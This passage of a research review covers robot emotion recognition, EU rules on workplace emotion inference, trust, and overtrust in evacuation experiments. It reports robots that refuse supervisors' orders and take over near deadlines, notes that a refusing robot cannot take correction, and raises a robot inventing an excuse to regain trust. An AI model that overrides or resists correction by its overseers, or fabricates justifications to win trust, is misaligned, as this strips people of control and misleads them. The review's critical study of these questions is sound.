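Newer models combine several channels but still make many errors on natural behaviour. In a competition at the Interspeech 2025 conference, teams built systems to sort clips of natural speech from podcasts into eight categories, such as anger, contempt and neutral. The winning system, MEDUSA, used both the sound and the words. Its macro-F1 score was just over 0.4 out of 1. This score penalizes both missed emotions and false detections, and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. Random guessing would score around 0.1, so MEDUSA did much better than chance but was still far from dependable.

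People labeled the clips in that competition by listening to them, so a correct classification matches how a speaker sounded to others. Listeners can agree and still be wrong about what the speaker felt, as can the experts who rated children's engagement.

A robot with a new supervisor also has to read someone who was not in its training data. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training their software on heart and skin signals from 16 people and using it on a seventeenth, repeating this for each person. The software was best at detecting whether a robot was in the room, and worse at distinguishing types of encounter.

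There are two reasons to be cautious about that success. Each person had eight recordings with robots and two without, so software that always answered "robot" would have been right 80% of the time. More importantly, the software learned to recognize whether robots were present, not whether the person was stressed. If someone was delighted by the robot dogs, the answer "robot" would still have counted as correct.

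Detectors can also be less accurate on real events than on staged ones. Ding and colleagues cite research in which fall detectors did worse on real falls than their results on simulated falls had suggested. Emotion detectors trained on acted frustration may well have more trouble, because frustration is harder to define than a fall and involves less movement.

Ding and colleagues had their own robot respond to simulated health alerts, so they could measure how soon it arrived (11.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 for a person already on site) without assuming that a sensor would detect the emergency. They recommend separately testing the estimate of a person's state, the robot's response and the final outcome. A robot that detects stress accurately can still do harm if it responds badly, and a sensible response may help even if the detector adds nothing.

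They also tested explicit commands, given through a ring with a microphone and motion sensor. Ten people gave a robot five different commands, and it did what they wanted in 90.4% of trials with speech and 88.8% with gestures. Recognition accuracy was higher in both cases, so some failures happened after the robot had recognized the command. The results suggest that a supervisor who wants the robot to slow down can often just tell it to, though they aren't comparable with scores for emotion recognition.

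### The robot that offered encouragement

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a robot that responded live to people's apparent emotions without a hidden operator. In November and December 2025, 29 people worked on two puzzles with Misty, a small talking robot. In one puzzle, they had to identify a thief among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. In the other, they searched technical logs for a missing robot, and Misty could offer general advice but didn't have the answer.

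The software inferred emotions only from a transcript of what people said. It assigned labels such as joy, frustration or anxiety, then translated them into broader states such as engagement, irritation or confusion. Because it didn't use facial expressions or tone of voice, it might have classified someone who said "great" in frustration as pleased.

For one group, Misty used these estimates to adapt what it said and how it moved. It encouraged people, acknowledged difficulty and offered guidance before they asked. For the other group, it answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The adaptation affected how much initiative Misty took in helping, but didn't give it control over anything new.

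| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as people experienced it (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Rating of how dependably the robot behaved (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Identified the right suspect | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |

Both differences in trust were statistically significant, but neither difference in performance was. The result for the suspects looks promising, but with 24 people it could easily be due to chance.

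The table leaves out five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of the exchanges. This is a reasonable way to test the robot when it works as intended, but it also removes the people for whom it worked worst. Heron and Lau acknowledge that the exclusions could have inflated the effect. With those sessions excluded, the responsive robot's advantage in their statistical model was about 15 points on the first trust scale and 13 on the second. With everyone included, it fell to about 7 on each, and both 95% intervals included zero.

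The emotion recognition also may not have contributed much. The responsive Misty expressed empathy in 13% of about 33 exchanges per session, or roughly four times, but the software detected frustration less than once per session on average. Misty may have made some of the other remarks in response to confusion or anxiety, but it seems to have offered a lot of sympathy while detecting little distress. Comparison with a third group, whose robot made the same supportive remarks at fixed times, would have helped test this. If that group had trusted its robot just as much, the supportive manner alone would explain the result.

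Some of the extra trust may have been deserved. The researchers judged 84% of the responsive robot's contributions to be helpful guidance, compared with 68% of the neutral robot's, and it was unhelpful less often. The responsive robot took about 20% longer to reply, but this evidently didn't put people off.

Still, people's trust didn't correlate significantly with how well they did on the puzzles. If Misty's autonomy had depended on these trust ratings, the responsive version would have had much more autonomy than the neutral one, even though its conversations hadn't clearly improved people's results.

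### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal left this ban in place.

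The Act's preamble gives scientific doubts as one reason for concern. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues had identified. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, which would remain a problem even if the technology became accurate. An employee may not feel free to refuse, and the ban has no exception for those who consent.

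The Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, but they settle several questions that matter for robots:

- The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, heartbeats and other bodily or behavioural characteristics. Analysis of written text alone falls outside it.
- Pain and fatigue are physical states and don't count as emotions. A system that detects a tired driver is therefore allowed without needing the safety exception.
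- "Safety" means protecting life and health. An employer can't use the exception to prevent theft or fraud.
- General monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify as a medical or safety use, and neither does a system for detecting burnout.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is usually legal but is classed as high-risk under the Act. The therapy robots in clinics would need the medical exception wherever the clinic was also a school, and it would be hard to find any exception for a classroom robot that inferred pupils' emotions from their faces.

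### If the supervisor is an employee

Most people who supervise robots at work are employees, so in the EU this ban affects many designs in this field. The table applies the Act and the guidelines to a robot arm with a paid supervisor. It is an interpretation, since no court has ruled on such a robot.

| What the robot does | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Infers frustration from the supervisor's face or voice and offers encouragement | Banned |
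| Tracks stress with a wristband and adjusts its autonomy to keep work flowing | Banned |
| Stops when a camera detects that the supervisor is falling asleep | Allowed, because sleepiness is a physical state |
| Follows the supervisor's gaze to check whether they are watching the arm | Probably allowed if it infers no emotion |
| Stops a dangerous arm when the supervisor's signals suggest fear | Possibly allowed for safety, if it is really necessary |
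| Slows down when the supervisor says "slow down" | Allowed |

It is less clear whether the ban covers Misty. Its software used the words people spoke but not the sound of their voices, so it might be exempt under the guidelines' reasoning about text. That argument would no longer apply if Misty also used tone of voice, which Heron and Lau suggest could make it more responsive.

It is also unclear whether estimating trust counts as recognizing emotion. Xu and Dudek's model, OPTIMo, works mainly from how well the robot performs and when the person takes over, which involves neither biometric data nor an obvious emotion. A system that inferred trust from skin conductance would use biometric data, so its maker would have to argue that trust is an attitude and not an emotion. That argument is weaker if the software infers distrust from an estimate of anxiety.

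The fear-detecting arm is the most likely to qualify for the safety exception, but the employer would have to explain why the arm needs to detect fear at all. A distance sensor can stop the arm before it gets near anyone, including a supervisor who is calm because they haven't noticed it coming.

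## Will people accept a robot that takes over, and does it help if it sounds worried?

A robot can express emotion as well as try to detect it. By sounding worried, it might alert a supervisor that a deadline is close, or prepare them for it to take over. Matthias Scheutz, Paul Schermerhorn and colleagues studied both the worried voice and the takeover in three linked experiments, published in 2006, 2009 and 2011. In each, a person and a robot pretend to explore a distant planet and have to send data to a spacecraft in orbit. Interference blocks the signal in most places, and only the robot can measure signal strength. The team must find a place where the signal is strong enough before time runs out.

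### A frightened voice

In *The Utility of Affect Expression in Natural Language Interactions*, Scheutz, Schermerhorn and Kramer (2006) had 24 male computer science and engineering students steer a real robot around a room with spoken commands such as "turn right" and "take a reading". Only two of the imaginary signal's six peaks were strong enough. The signal weakened so quickly with distance that even the strongest possible peak would have worked only within a metre.

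After one minute, the robot announced that its battery was low. After two, it warned that one minute was left, and after three the battery "died" and the team failed. The warnings were meant to cause stress, and the students' average rating of their own stress did rise, from 3.70 at the start of the task to 5.67 after the first warning.

In one group, the robot's voice stayed neutral. In another, it sounded more frightened after each battery warning and stayed that way. In the last group, it sounded frightened temporarily when software detected stress in the student's voice. The speech software made the voice sound frightened by raising its pitch, widening its pitch range, speeding it up and adding a quiver.

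The stress detector also relied on pitch. It measured the student's voice in 20-millisecond snippets and averaged the pitch over each word. Students spoke calmly at first, which gave the software a baseline for each voice. It then marked a word as stressed if its pitch was above the speaker's average, and classified the speaker as stressed if enough of their recent words were marked. About half of a calm speaker's words will be above their own average, so the classification depends heavily on how many marked words count as enough. Someone repeating a command that the robot has misheard may also raise their pitch without being afraid.

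The three groups' times didn't differ significantly (p = 0.106; chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in ten). But the two groups that heard a frightened voice, when combined, had significantly different times from the neutral group (p = 0.038). The three groups also differed significantly in whether they succeeded (p < 0.01). Scheutz and colleagues concluded that expressing emotion at the right time can improve a team's performance.

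That conclusion is less certain than the last two results suggest, because the researchers moved some students from the stress-detecting robot's group to the neutral group. These students had never heard a frightened voice, either because they finished in the first minute or because the software detected no stress. The researchers also recruited three more people.

Moving the fast finishers probably worked against the hypothesis, since it gave the neutral group some easy successes. Moving the students who didn't sound stressed could have worked in either direction. The groups were also no longer random, and with so few people, moving a handful can change the result. Analysing everyone in the group they were first assigned to would have been safer.

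The frightened voice may have helped because it constantly reminded people of the deadline, not because it expressed fear. The robot could have given the same reminder by calmly counting down the seconds.

### When the deadline outranks the supervisor

In the 2006 experiment, the person gave all the orders. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* reports the 2009 experiment, in which the robot could also refuse them. Its software gave each goal a priority and acted on the highest:

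$$\text{priority}=\text{importance}\times\text{urgency}$$

Importance is the expected benefit of reaching the goal minus its costs. Urgency rises in a straight line as the goal's deadline approaches. (The 2006 software had also included the robot's "mood". Repeated failures to recognize words, for example, made the costs of a goal count for more. The 2009 version left mood out and kept the benefits and costs fixed.)

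Obeying orders was one of the robot's goals. It had a benefit of 1,800 and a cost of 600, so its importance was 1,200. Its urgency was always 0.5, which gave it a constant priority of 600. Transmitting the data had the same benefit but a cost of only 200, so its importance was 1,600. Its urgency rose from 0 to 0.46 over the four minutes of each run. It overtook obedience when

$$1600\times\frac{0.46\,t}{240}=600\quad\Rightarrow\quad t\approx195.7\text{ seconds}$$

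| Seconds elapsed | Priority of obeying | Priority of transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 184 |
| 120 | 600 | 368 |
| 180 | 600 | 552 |
| 210 | 600 | 644 |

From then on, the robot would start the transmission without an order. Transmission took 15 seconds, so this left enough time to finish. Under a separate goal, the robot went looking for a good location after 150 seconds if it wasn't already at one. During that search it refused any order that got in the way and explained, "Sorry, I cannot stop right now".

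The researchers chose these numbers to produce a takeover at a convenient moment. If they had set the importance of obedience at 1,500 instead of 1,200, its priority would have been 750. The priority of transmission never gets above 736, so the robot would have obeyed to the end, even if that meant failing. The formula doesn't include the supervisor's trust, attention or stress, so the robot takes over because of the time, whoever is giving the orders.

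### Ten people and a robot that refused

Ten students, mostly undergraduates, each did three runs with a robot that only obeyed and three with one that could take over. The robot appeared on a screen as a simple shape on a map, and the researchers told the students it was a real robot in an identical room elsewhere. Meanwhile, the students had to find boxes around their own room and solve the multiplication problems inside, a task that stood in for measuring rocks.

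| | Robot that only obeyed | Robot that could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands the student gave | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1–9) | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1–9) | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The gain in transmissions is large and clearly not due to chance, but the gain in correct answers might be. The reported p-value of 0.08 for correct answers fits a test that looks for a difference in only one direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.17.

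Surprisingly, although the robot refused orders from nine of the ten students, on average they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that never refused an order (last row). The researchers concluded that people were willing to overlook disobedience that helped the team.

They may have been, but the obedient robot's score of 4.7 is also strange, because it had followed every order it could and people still rated it near the middle of the disobedience scale. Perhaps some of them counted it as disobedience when the robot didn't do what they had meant, in which case the question measured refusals poorly. The ratings also varied so much between people that a sample of ten could easily have missed a difference of a point or two.

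A hidden helper listened to the students and typed in what they said, and the robot's software handled everything else. The researchers wanted to be sure that when the robot ignored an order, it wasn't because of a speech recognition error. This made the refusals easier to recognize. Supervisors of a robot that mishears them won't always be able to tell a refusal from an error.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

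Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Disentangling the Effects of Robot Affect, Embodiment, and Autonomy*, then combined the voice and the takeover in one much larger experiment. They divided 101 people, mostly students, into eight groups. The robot was either in the room or on a screen, could take over or only obey, and spoke in a neutral voice or one that sounded more and more stressed as the deadline approached. Each person did three trials of three and a half minutes, all with the same kind of robot.

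After about two minutes, the robot that could take over went to find the transmission point and refused any order to move elsewhere. It still followed orders that didn't interfere with the search, such as a request for a signal reading.

People with the robot that took over succeeded in an average of 2.57 of their three trials, compared with 1.16 for people with the obedient robot. They also gave far fewer commands (64.48 instead of 93.97). This replicated the 2009 result with ten times as many people.

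The finding about disobedience did not hold up this time, as people rated the robot that took over as more disobedient, at 4.93 compared with 3.53 on a nine-point scale. But its takeovers had no significant overall effect on how cooperative or annoying they found it. This is better evidence of acceptance than the 2009 ratings, because these people evidently knew that the robot had refused them.

The stressed voice didn't make teams more successful. People recognized the emotion in it, and it annoyed them. The average annoyance rating was 5.20 with the stressed voice and 3.78 with the neutral one. People also found the robot less cooperative when it sounded stressed, although it behaved exactly the same way.

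The voice may have seemed to help in 2006 but not in 2011 because the earlier benefit was a fluke of a small sample and rearranged groups. But the task had also changed. In 2011, every robot announced the remaining time every 30 seconds, so a stressed voice gave people no new information. In 2006, the robot gave only two warnings, and a frightened voice between them may have kept people aware of the deadline. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require comparing a frightened robot with a calm one that gives equally frequent reminders.

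How annoying the stressed voice was depended on the kind of robot:

| | Neutral voice | Stressed voice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in the room, takes over | Less annoying | More annoying |
| Robot in the room, only obeys | Less annoying | Less annoying |
| Robot on a screen, takes over | Less annoying | Less annoying |
| Robot on a screen, only obeys | Less annoying | More annoying |

Schermerhorn and Scheutz suggest that a shape on a screen seems absurd if it sounds stressed but can't act without orders, whereas if it takes over, the stress explains why. They also suggest that a physical robot doesn't need to sound worried, because people can see it doing the job. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the pattern was only marginally significant (p = 0.052), with 11 to 14 people in each group.

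There is stronger evidence for a simpler pattern (p = 0.011), which also matters more for acceptance. People found the obedient robot more annoying on a screen, but found the robot that took over more annoying when it was in the room with them. The researchers had wondered in 2009 whether sharing a room with a disobedient robot would make people less relaxed about it, and this result suggests that it does. People's approval of a takeover on a screen is therefore a poor guide to how a picker will feel about an arm that keeps moving beside them after they have told it to stop.

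### What the voice does to people's attention

Donahue and Scheutz, in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Affect and Embodiment on Attention*, went back to video of 55 people doing this kind of task and recorded where they looked and what they said. These records show what people were doing from moment to moment, which ratings and success rates don't.

While the robot was talking in the neutral voice, people looked up at it about two thirds more often when it was on a screen than when it was physically present. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people could follow the physical robot out of the corner of their eye, or had less confidence in the simulated one. The result also complicates Schermerhorn and Scheutz's view that a physical robot attracts more attention, which they based on people giving it more commands.

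When the robot sounded stressed, men looked at it less often while it spoke, and women looked slightly more often. The 2006 experiment couldn't have revealed this difference because all its participants were men.

The stressed voice also seemed to affect how people behaved in later trials. Each trial began with a neutral voice, even for people whose robot would later sound stressed. In the first trial, these people showed no sign of behaving differently from the others. In the opening minutes of the next two trials, they looked at the physical robot more often than people who had never heard the stressed voice, and at the simulated robot less often. If this is right, a robot that sounds worried in one emergency will also affect how people watch it on the next job.

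These findings need repeating before anyone designs a robot around them. Donahue and Scheutz compared many pairs of groups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences they found are likely due to chance.

### A robot that "hopes" for blue

The robots in these experiments sounded stressed because a deadline was near. A learning robot can instead express emotions based on how well the learning is going, which might show its teacher something they couldn't otherwise see. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) tested this with 61 adults, who taught a small humanoid robot the words for three colours. The person named a colour, the robot changed its eye colour, and the person told it whether it was right.

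The robot used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best. After each action it calculated a temporal difference, or how much better or worse things had turned out than it had predicted:

$$\text{temporal difference}=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{next}}-Q_{\text{now}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward the robot has just received, $Q_{\text{now}}$ is the total reward it had predicted, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the reward it now predicts from the next step, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the result was above 0.2, the robot displayed joy, with a pose and a word such as "Hooray". If it was below −0.2, the robot displayed distress. It displayed hope when it predicted a large positive difference and fear when it predicted a large negative one.

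Suppose the robot predicts a reward of 0.3 for turning its eyes blue, gets 1, and the round ends. The reward is 0.7 higher than predicted, so the robot displays joy. Once it has learned the colour, it predicts 1 and gets 1, so it displays no emotion. The emotions should therefore fade as the robot learns, which in principle lets the teacher see its progress.

About 20 people taught a robot with no emotions, another 20 taught one that displayed them, and the remaining 21 taught one that also explained its hope or fear, for instance by announcing which colour it was hoping for. The robots learned equally fast in all three groups, and people chose colours in much the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the robot with emotions more novel than the one without.

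Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such displays neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. With groups this small, a safer conclusion is that any effect was probably not large. Their explanation is more useful than the result. Teachers could easily keep track of three colours. They also had no reason to act on the robot's displays, because a teacher whose robot shows fear of blue still has to teach it blue. And since the teacher chose every colour, the robot never did anything on its own that the teacher might need to stop.

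A supervisor's situation differs in all these respects. If an orchard robot is about to reach past a branch and its software predicts a poor result, a display of fear gives the supervisor a reason to stop it. But a plain announcement that the arm will probably fail would give the same warning and leave less to interpret.

### Refusing with a reason

In the transmission experiments, the robot refused orders to finish a job that both partners wanted done. People may react differently if a refusal leaves them stuck. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, a player called the robot to a fire and it didn't come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see.

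Half the players got the message "I'm busy," while the others got an explanation that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

| | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust dropped sharply in both groups, so the explanation didn't reduce the initial drop. It seems to have helped afterwards, once the robot went back to putting out fires. The result is less clear on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, where trust fell by nearly the same amount without the explanation (6.35 points) as with it (5.79 points).

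Players also could not check the explanation. It was true in this case, but a robot that had wandered off and made up an evacuation as an excuse might have regained just as much trust.

People judge a refusal more favourably if they can see that the robot is right. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked volunteers from two US Navy research centres to read about two warehouse robots. A worker orders each robot to put down a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One robot complies, while the other refuses and cites safety regulations. The 55 people in the analysis rated the robot that refused as more trustworthy (3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.84) and were more willing to rely on it. They found it slightly less predictable, and they wanted a good way to monitor its decisions just as much as they did for the other robot.

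These readers knew about the emergency exit from the story. A worker who gives such an order in real life has probably forgotten the exit or doesn't know it is there, so the robot has to mention it when explaining its refusal. Zhu and Williams studied orders that a robot should refuse both because they break a norm and because the robot can't carry them out. Their results suggest that the robot should always mention the norm. For example, if the pallet is also too heavy and the robot mentions only the weight, the worker may send a stronger robot to block the exit.

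Offering an alternative may also help. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2022 position paper, describes a handheld robot that helps its user lay red and black tiles in a pattern. When the pattern needs no more black tiles, the robot refuses to pick one up and points to the red stack, so its refusal only keeps the user from making a mistake.

### The test that matters most

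All the robots that refused orders in these studies were right to do so. The robot in the transmission task was much better than people at finding the right spot, and the researchers had designed the task to make that advantage clear. The planet, the data and the dying battery were pretend, so nobody lost anything real if the robot failed. These experiments show that people will put up with a competent robot that overrules them in a game, but not that they could tell if the robot was incompetent.

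*Dynamic Robot Autonomy* proposed testing this with "incompetent autonomy", in which a robot's independent decisions harm the mission to varying degrees. The 2011 experiment didn't include that test.

The priority formula wouldn't have prevented such harm. The expected benefit of transmitting could take account of the robot's chance of success, but the experiment fixed this benefit at 1,800, so a robot with a broken signal sensor would have stopped obeying at the same second as one with a working sensor. If the designers had multiplied the benefit by the chance of success and left the obedience goal unchanged, transmitting would have taken priority over obeying before the deadline only if that chance was above about 84%.

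Average results can hide the problem too. In 2011, the robot that took over succeeded in about 86% of trials, while people directing the obedient robot succeeded in 39%. If the first robot's sensor had failed in half of its trials, and it had failed the mission each time, it would still have had a higher average success rate, at about 43%. But in the trials where its sensor failed, it would have been refusing orders from someone who might have saved the mission.

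People may not object in time. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two thirds of participants making simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, although the researchers had warned them that its advice could be wrong. The advice was in fact random. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human Robot Collaboration*, people controlled a robot remotely with help from automation that made mistakes. The type and frequency of the errors affected performance and workload, but only partly affected how much people liked and used the automation.

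Unjustified refusals could have the opposite effect and make people impatient. Briggs and Wasylyshyn expect that people could trust a robot less if it often refuses harmless orders, or misses real hazards, than if it simply obeys. They were collecting data on such robots when they published their results.

The usual model for a robot that refuses orders is a guide dog. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) describes a dog that won't step into a crosswalk when told to, because it can see a danger its handler can't. The transmission robot had the same kind of advantage, since only it could measure the signal. But a supervisor can also know things the robot doesn't, for example that its sensor is faulty or the deadline has moved, so the supervisor should be able to correct a refusal.

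The World Economic Forum (2015) describes a robot called Dempster that can take some account of what a person tells it. When told to walk off a ledge, it refuses and explains why, but it agrees once it is offered a way to survive the fall. The transmission robot also gave its reasons, but it couldn't use a reply. A supervisor who knew that its sensor was broken could only repeat the order, and the robot would refuse again.

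## Can a friendly manner or an apology win a robot more trust than it deserves?

A robot that refuses an order needs its supervisor to believe it has a good reason. Being friendly or apologizing for earlier mistakes may help with that, but neither makes the robot better at its job.

### Trust as accepting a risk

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines trust as the belief, held by a person who has put something at risk, that someone else will act to reduce that risk. Its example is the trust fall, in which one person leans backwards and another is supposed to catch them. Leaning back takes trust because the person could have stayed upright, will get hurt if nobody catches them, and has to decide before knowing whether anyone will.

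Most of their experiments were about robots that guide people out of buildings in an emergency. The choice such a robot presents might look like this, with invented points:

| | Robot's route is clear | Robot's route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot | 10 | −50 |
| Use the marked exit | 5 | 5 |

This situation meets their conditions for requiring trust. The quality of the robot's guidance matters only to someone who follows it. Following good guidance is better than ignoring the robot, and ignoring the robot is better than following bad guidance. The last condition is that the person thinks the guidance is likely enough to be good.

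Wagner and colleagues calculate the risk as the possible loss multiplied by its probability. The loss here is 60 points, the difference between 10 and −50. For someone who believes that the route is clear with probability $p$, the risk is

$$R=60\,(1-p)$$

They follow the robot if $R$ is below the amount of risk they will tolerate. Someone who just wants the best average result will tolerate 5 points of risk, because a clear route is 5 points better than the marked exit, so they follow the robot only if $p$ is above about 0.92.

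In this formula, $p$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the route is clear, and the robot's manner can change it. Suppose the route is really clear 80% of the time, and a friendly, confident manner raises the person's estimate from 85% to 95%. They follow the robot and average −2 points instead of the 5 they would get from the marked exit. If the route were really clear 97% of the time, the same manner would help them, because following the robot would average 8.2 points.

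Wagner and colleagues tested their conditions for trust by having 128 people read short stories about investing, finding a way out and hiring. When a story met the conditions, 93% of answers agreed that it involved trust, but when a story didn't meet them, only 66% agreed that trust was absent. This suggests that people often see trust in situations that don't meet the conditions.

### Ability and intentions

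A robot can lead someone the wrong way because it can't find the exit or because it is trying to do something else, such as keep a corridor clear for firefighters. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues separated trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intentions, meaning what people think it is trying to achieve.

In one experiment, 400 people played an online game with a simulated drone that searched for targets. The drone was either good or bad at flying in poor weather, and either cautious or inclined to gamble on places with more targets. For each search, people could let the drone choose where to go or give up points to steer it themselves. After five searches, they had to decide whether to let it make maps and whether to let it fight fires. Mapping took the same flying ability but raised a new question about the drone's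 priorities. Firefighting needed a different ability, though the drone's attitude to risk still mattered.

People's overall trust in the drone wasn't enough to predict whether they would hand it a new task. Their estimates of its ability and of its intentions also mattered, and seemed to carry over to new tasks separately. This is a problem for most of the models that robots use to choose their autonomy level, because they represent trust with one number. A supervisor may be sure that a robot arm can reach an apple and still expect it to break the branch to save time.

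People may take a robot's friendly manner as evidence of ability, though it is at best evidence of good intentions. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found this with a robot dog. Eighty students took turns with the dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. The dog either found useful cubes or made frequent errors. During the student's turn, it also either waited at a distance or followed along, doing a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and shaking and lowering its head when the cube was useless. A hidden operator controlled the dog.

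The students then rated their trust in the dog's ability. They trusted the attentive dog that searched badly about as much as a dog that searched well. When the dog was inattentive, searching badly lowered their trust substantially.

With only about 20 students for each kind of dog, the study could have missed a modest difference between two kinds. The attentive dog also gave people some reason to think it was capable, because it celebrated over useful cubes and not over useless ones, and so seemed able to tell them apart. An attentive dog that only stayed close would have been a better test of friendliness alone.

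### Following a bad guide through smoke

The best-known evidence that people trust robots too much comes from an experiment with a staged fire. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes how a robot led each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

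While the participant read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was lit up and pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost.

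The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Even then, most people didn't leave the way they had come in.

In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette counts 37 of all 42 participants as following the robot, two as waiting beside it and three as leaving by the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 11 of 16 who followed a robot that had failed more obviously. (Wagner and colleagues later put the number who followed or waited at 40, one more than Robinette's figures give.)

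### Why did they follow it?

The researchers had expected the opposite because of their online simulations. In one, 71% of participants followed a robot that had taken them straight to a meeting room, but only 24% followed one that had taken a detour. Several things could explain why people behaved so differently in the simulations.

Many participants said they hadn't noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. If so, they weren't choosing to trust the robot over the sign. Wagner and colleagues accept that, in that case, the situation may not have met their own conditions for trust.

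**The participants were deferring to the experimenters.** The researchers had told them to follow a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Some participants later dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they hadn't felt in immediate danger. Participants could reasonably assume that a university wouldn't let its own robot lead volunteers into a fire, and anyone who assumed this was trusting the university rather than the robot.

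People in emergencies tend to accept instructions. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that they may also shift responsibility to the robot when their safety depends on it.

When asked afterwards, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. This suggests they trusted the robot, but they may have worked out their trust from what they had just done.

A field experiment makes it less likely that deference to experimenters is the full explanation. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, had a robot wait outside a locked university dormitory and ask passers-by to let it in. These people hadn't signed up for a study, and no experimenter was instructing them. Wagner and colleagues report that groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it appeared to be delivering food. Of the 15 individuals and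 groups who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. However, holding a door takes little effort, and people may have felt silly refusing.

Later evacuation experiments have confirmed that people follow robots, but not that they follow robots they know to be bad guides. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, tested 112 people and reported that 95.28% followed the robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. That percentage fits 101 of 106 people, so it probably excludes a few participants. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a procedure in which an experimenter again introduced the robot as the participant's guide, so people may have followed it out of deference to the experimenter.

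People may also follow a crowd instead of a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which most participants followed a crowd running to a different exit. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* cites another group's trial in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. Wagner warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency.

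The experiments also add to the evidence that reliance is a poor measure of trust. In an earlier maze game that paid a bonus for speed, people said they had lost trust in a bad guide but often kept using it because they thought it was better than no guide. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), many people were likely to follow a healthcare robot's advice even when they suspected it was malfunctioning.

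### What an apology can repair

Research on trust repair, or how a robot can regain trust after a mistake, has mostly studied four things the robot can say. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) explains that apologies are supposed to work by encouraging forgiveness, and explanations by informing people. Whether the person *should* trust the robot more depends on the facts behind what it says.

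| Strategy | Example | When it justifies more trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I dropped it" | The robot detected its own mistake |
| Explanation | "There was a smudge on my camera" | This is true, and someone has cleaned the camera |
| Promise | "I'll do better this time" | Something about the robot has changed |
| Denial | "Somebody mislabelled the shelf" | The fault really lay elsewhere |

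Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested an apology and a promise to be a better guide in the simulated office where a detour had cut the share of people who followed the robot from 71% to 24%. The robot gave its message either right after the detour or later, when the fire alarm had sounded and people had 30 seconds to get out. Neither message made a significant difference when given right after the detour. When given during the emergency, both raised the share of followers to about the level for the robot that had made no detour.

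Robinette and colleagues recommend that a robot wait to address its mistake until it next needs the person's trust. The evidence for waiting is good for promises, but for apologies the difference between early and late was not significant (p = 0.089). Their analysis left out the 29% of people who couldn't correctly identify what the robot had said, so the effect on everyone who saw a message was probably smaller.

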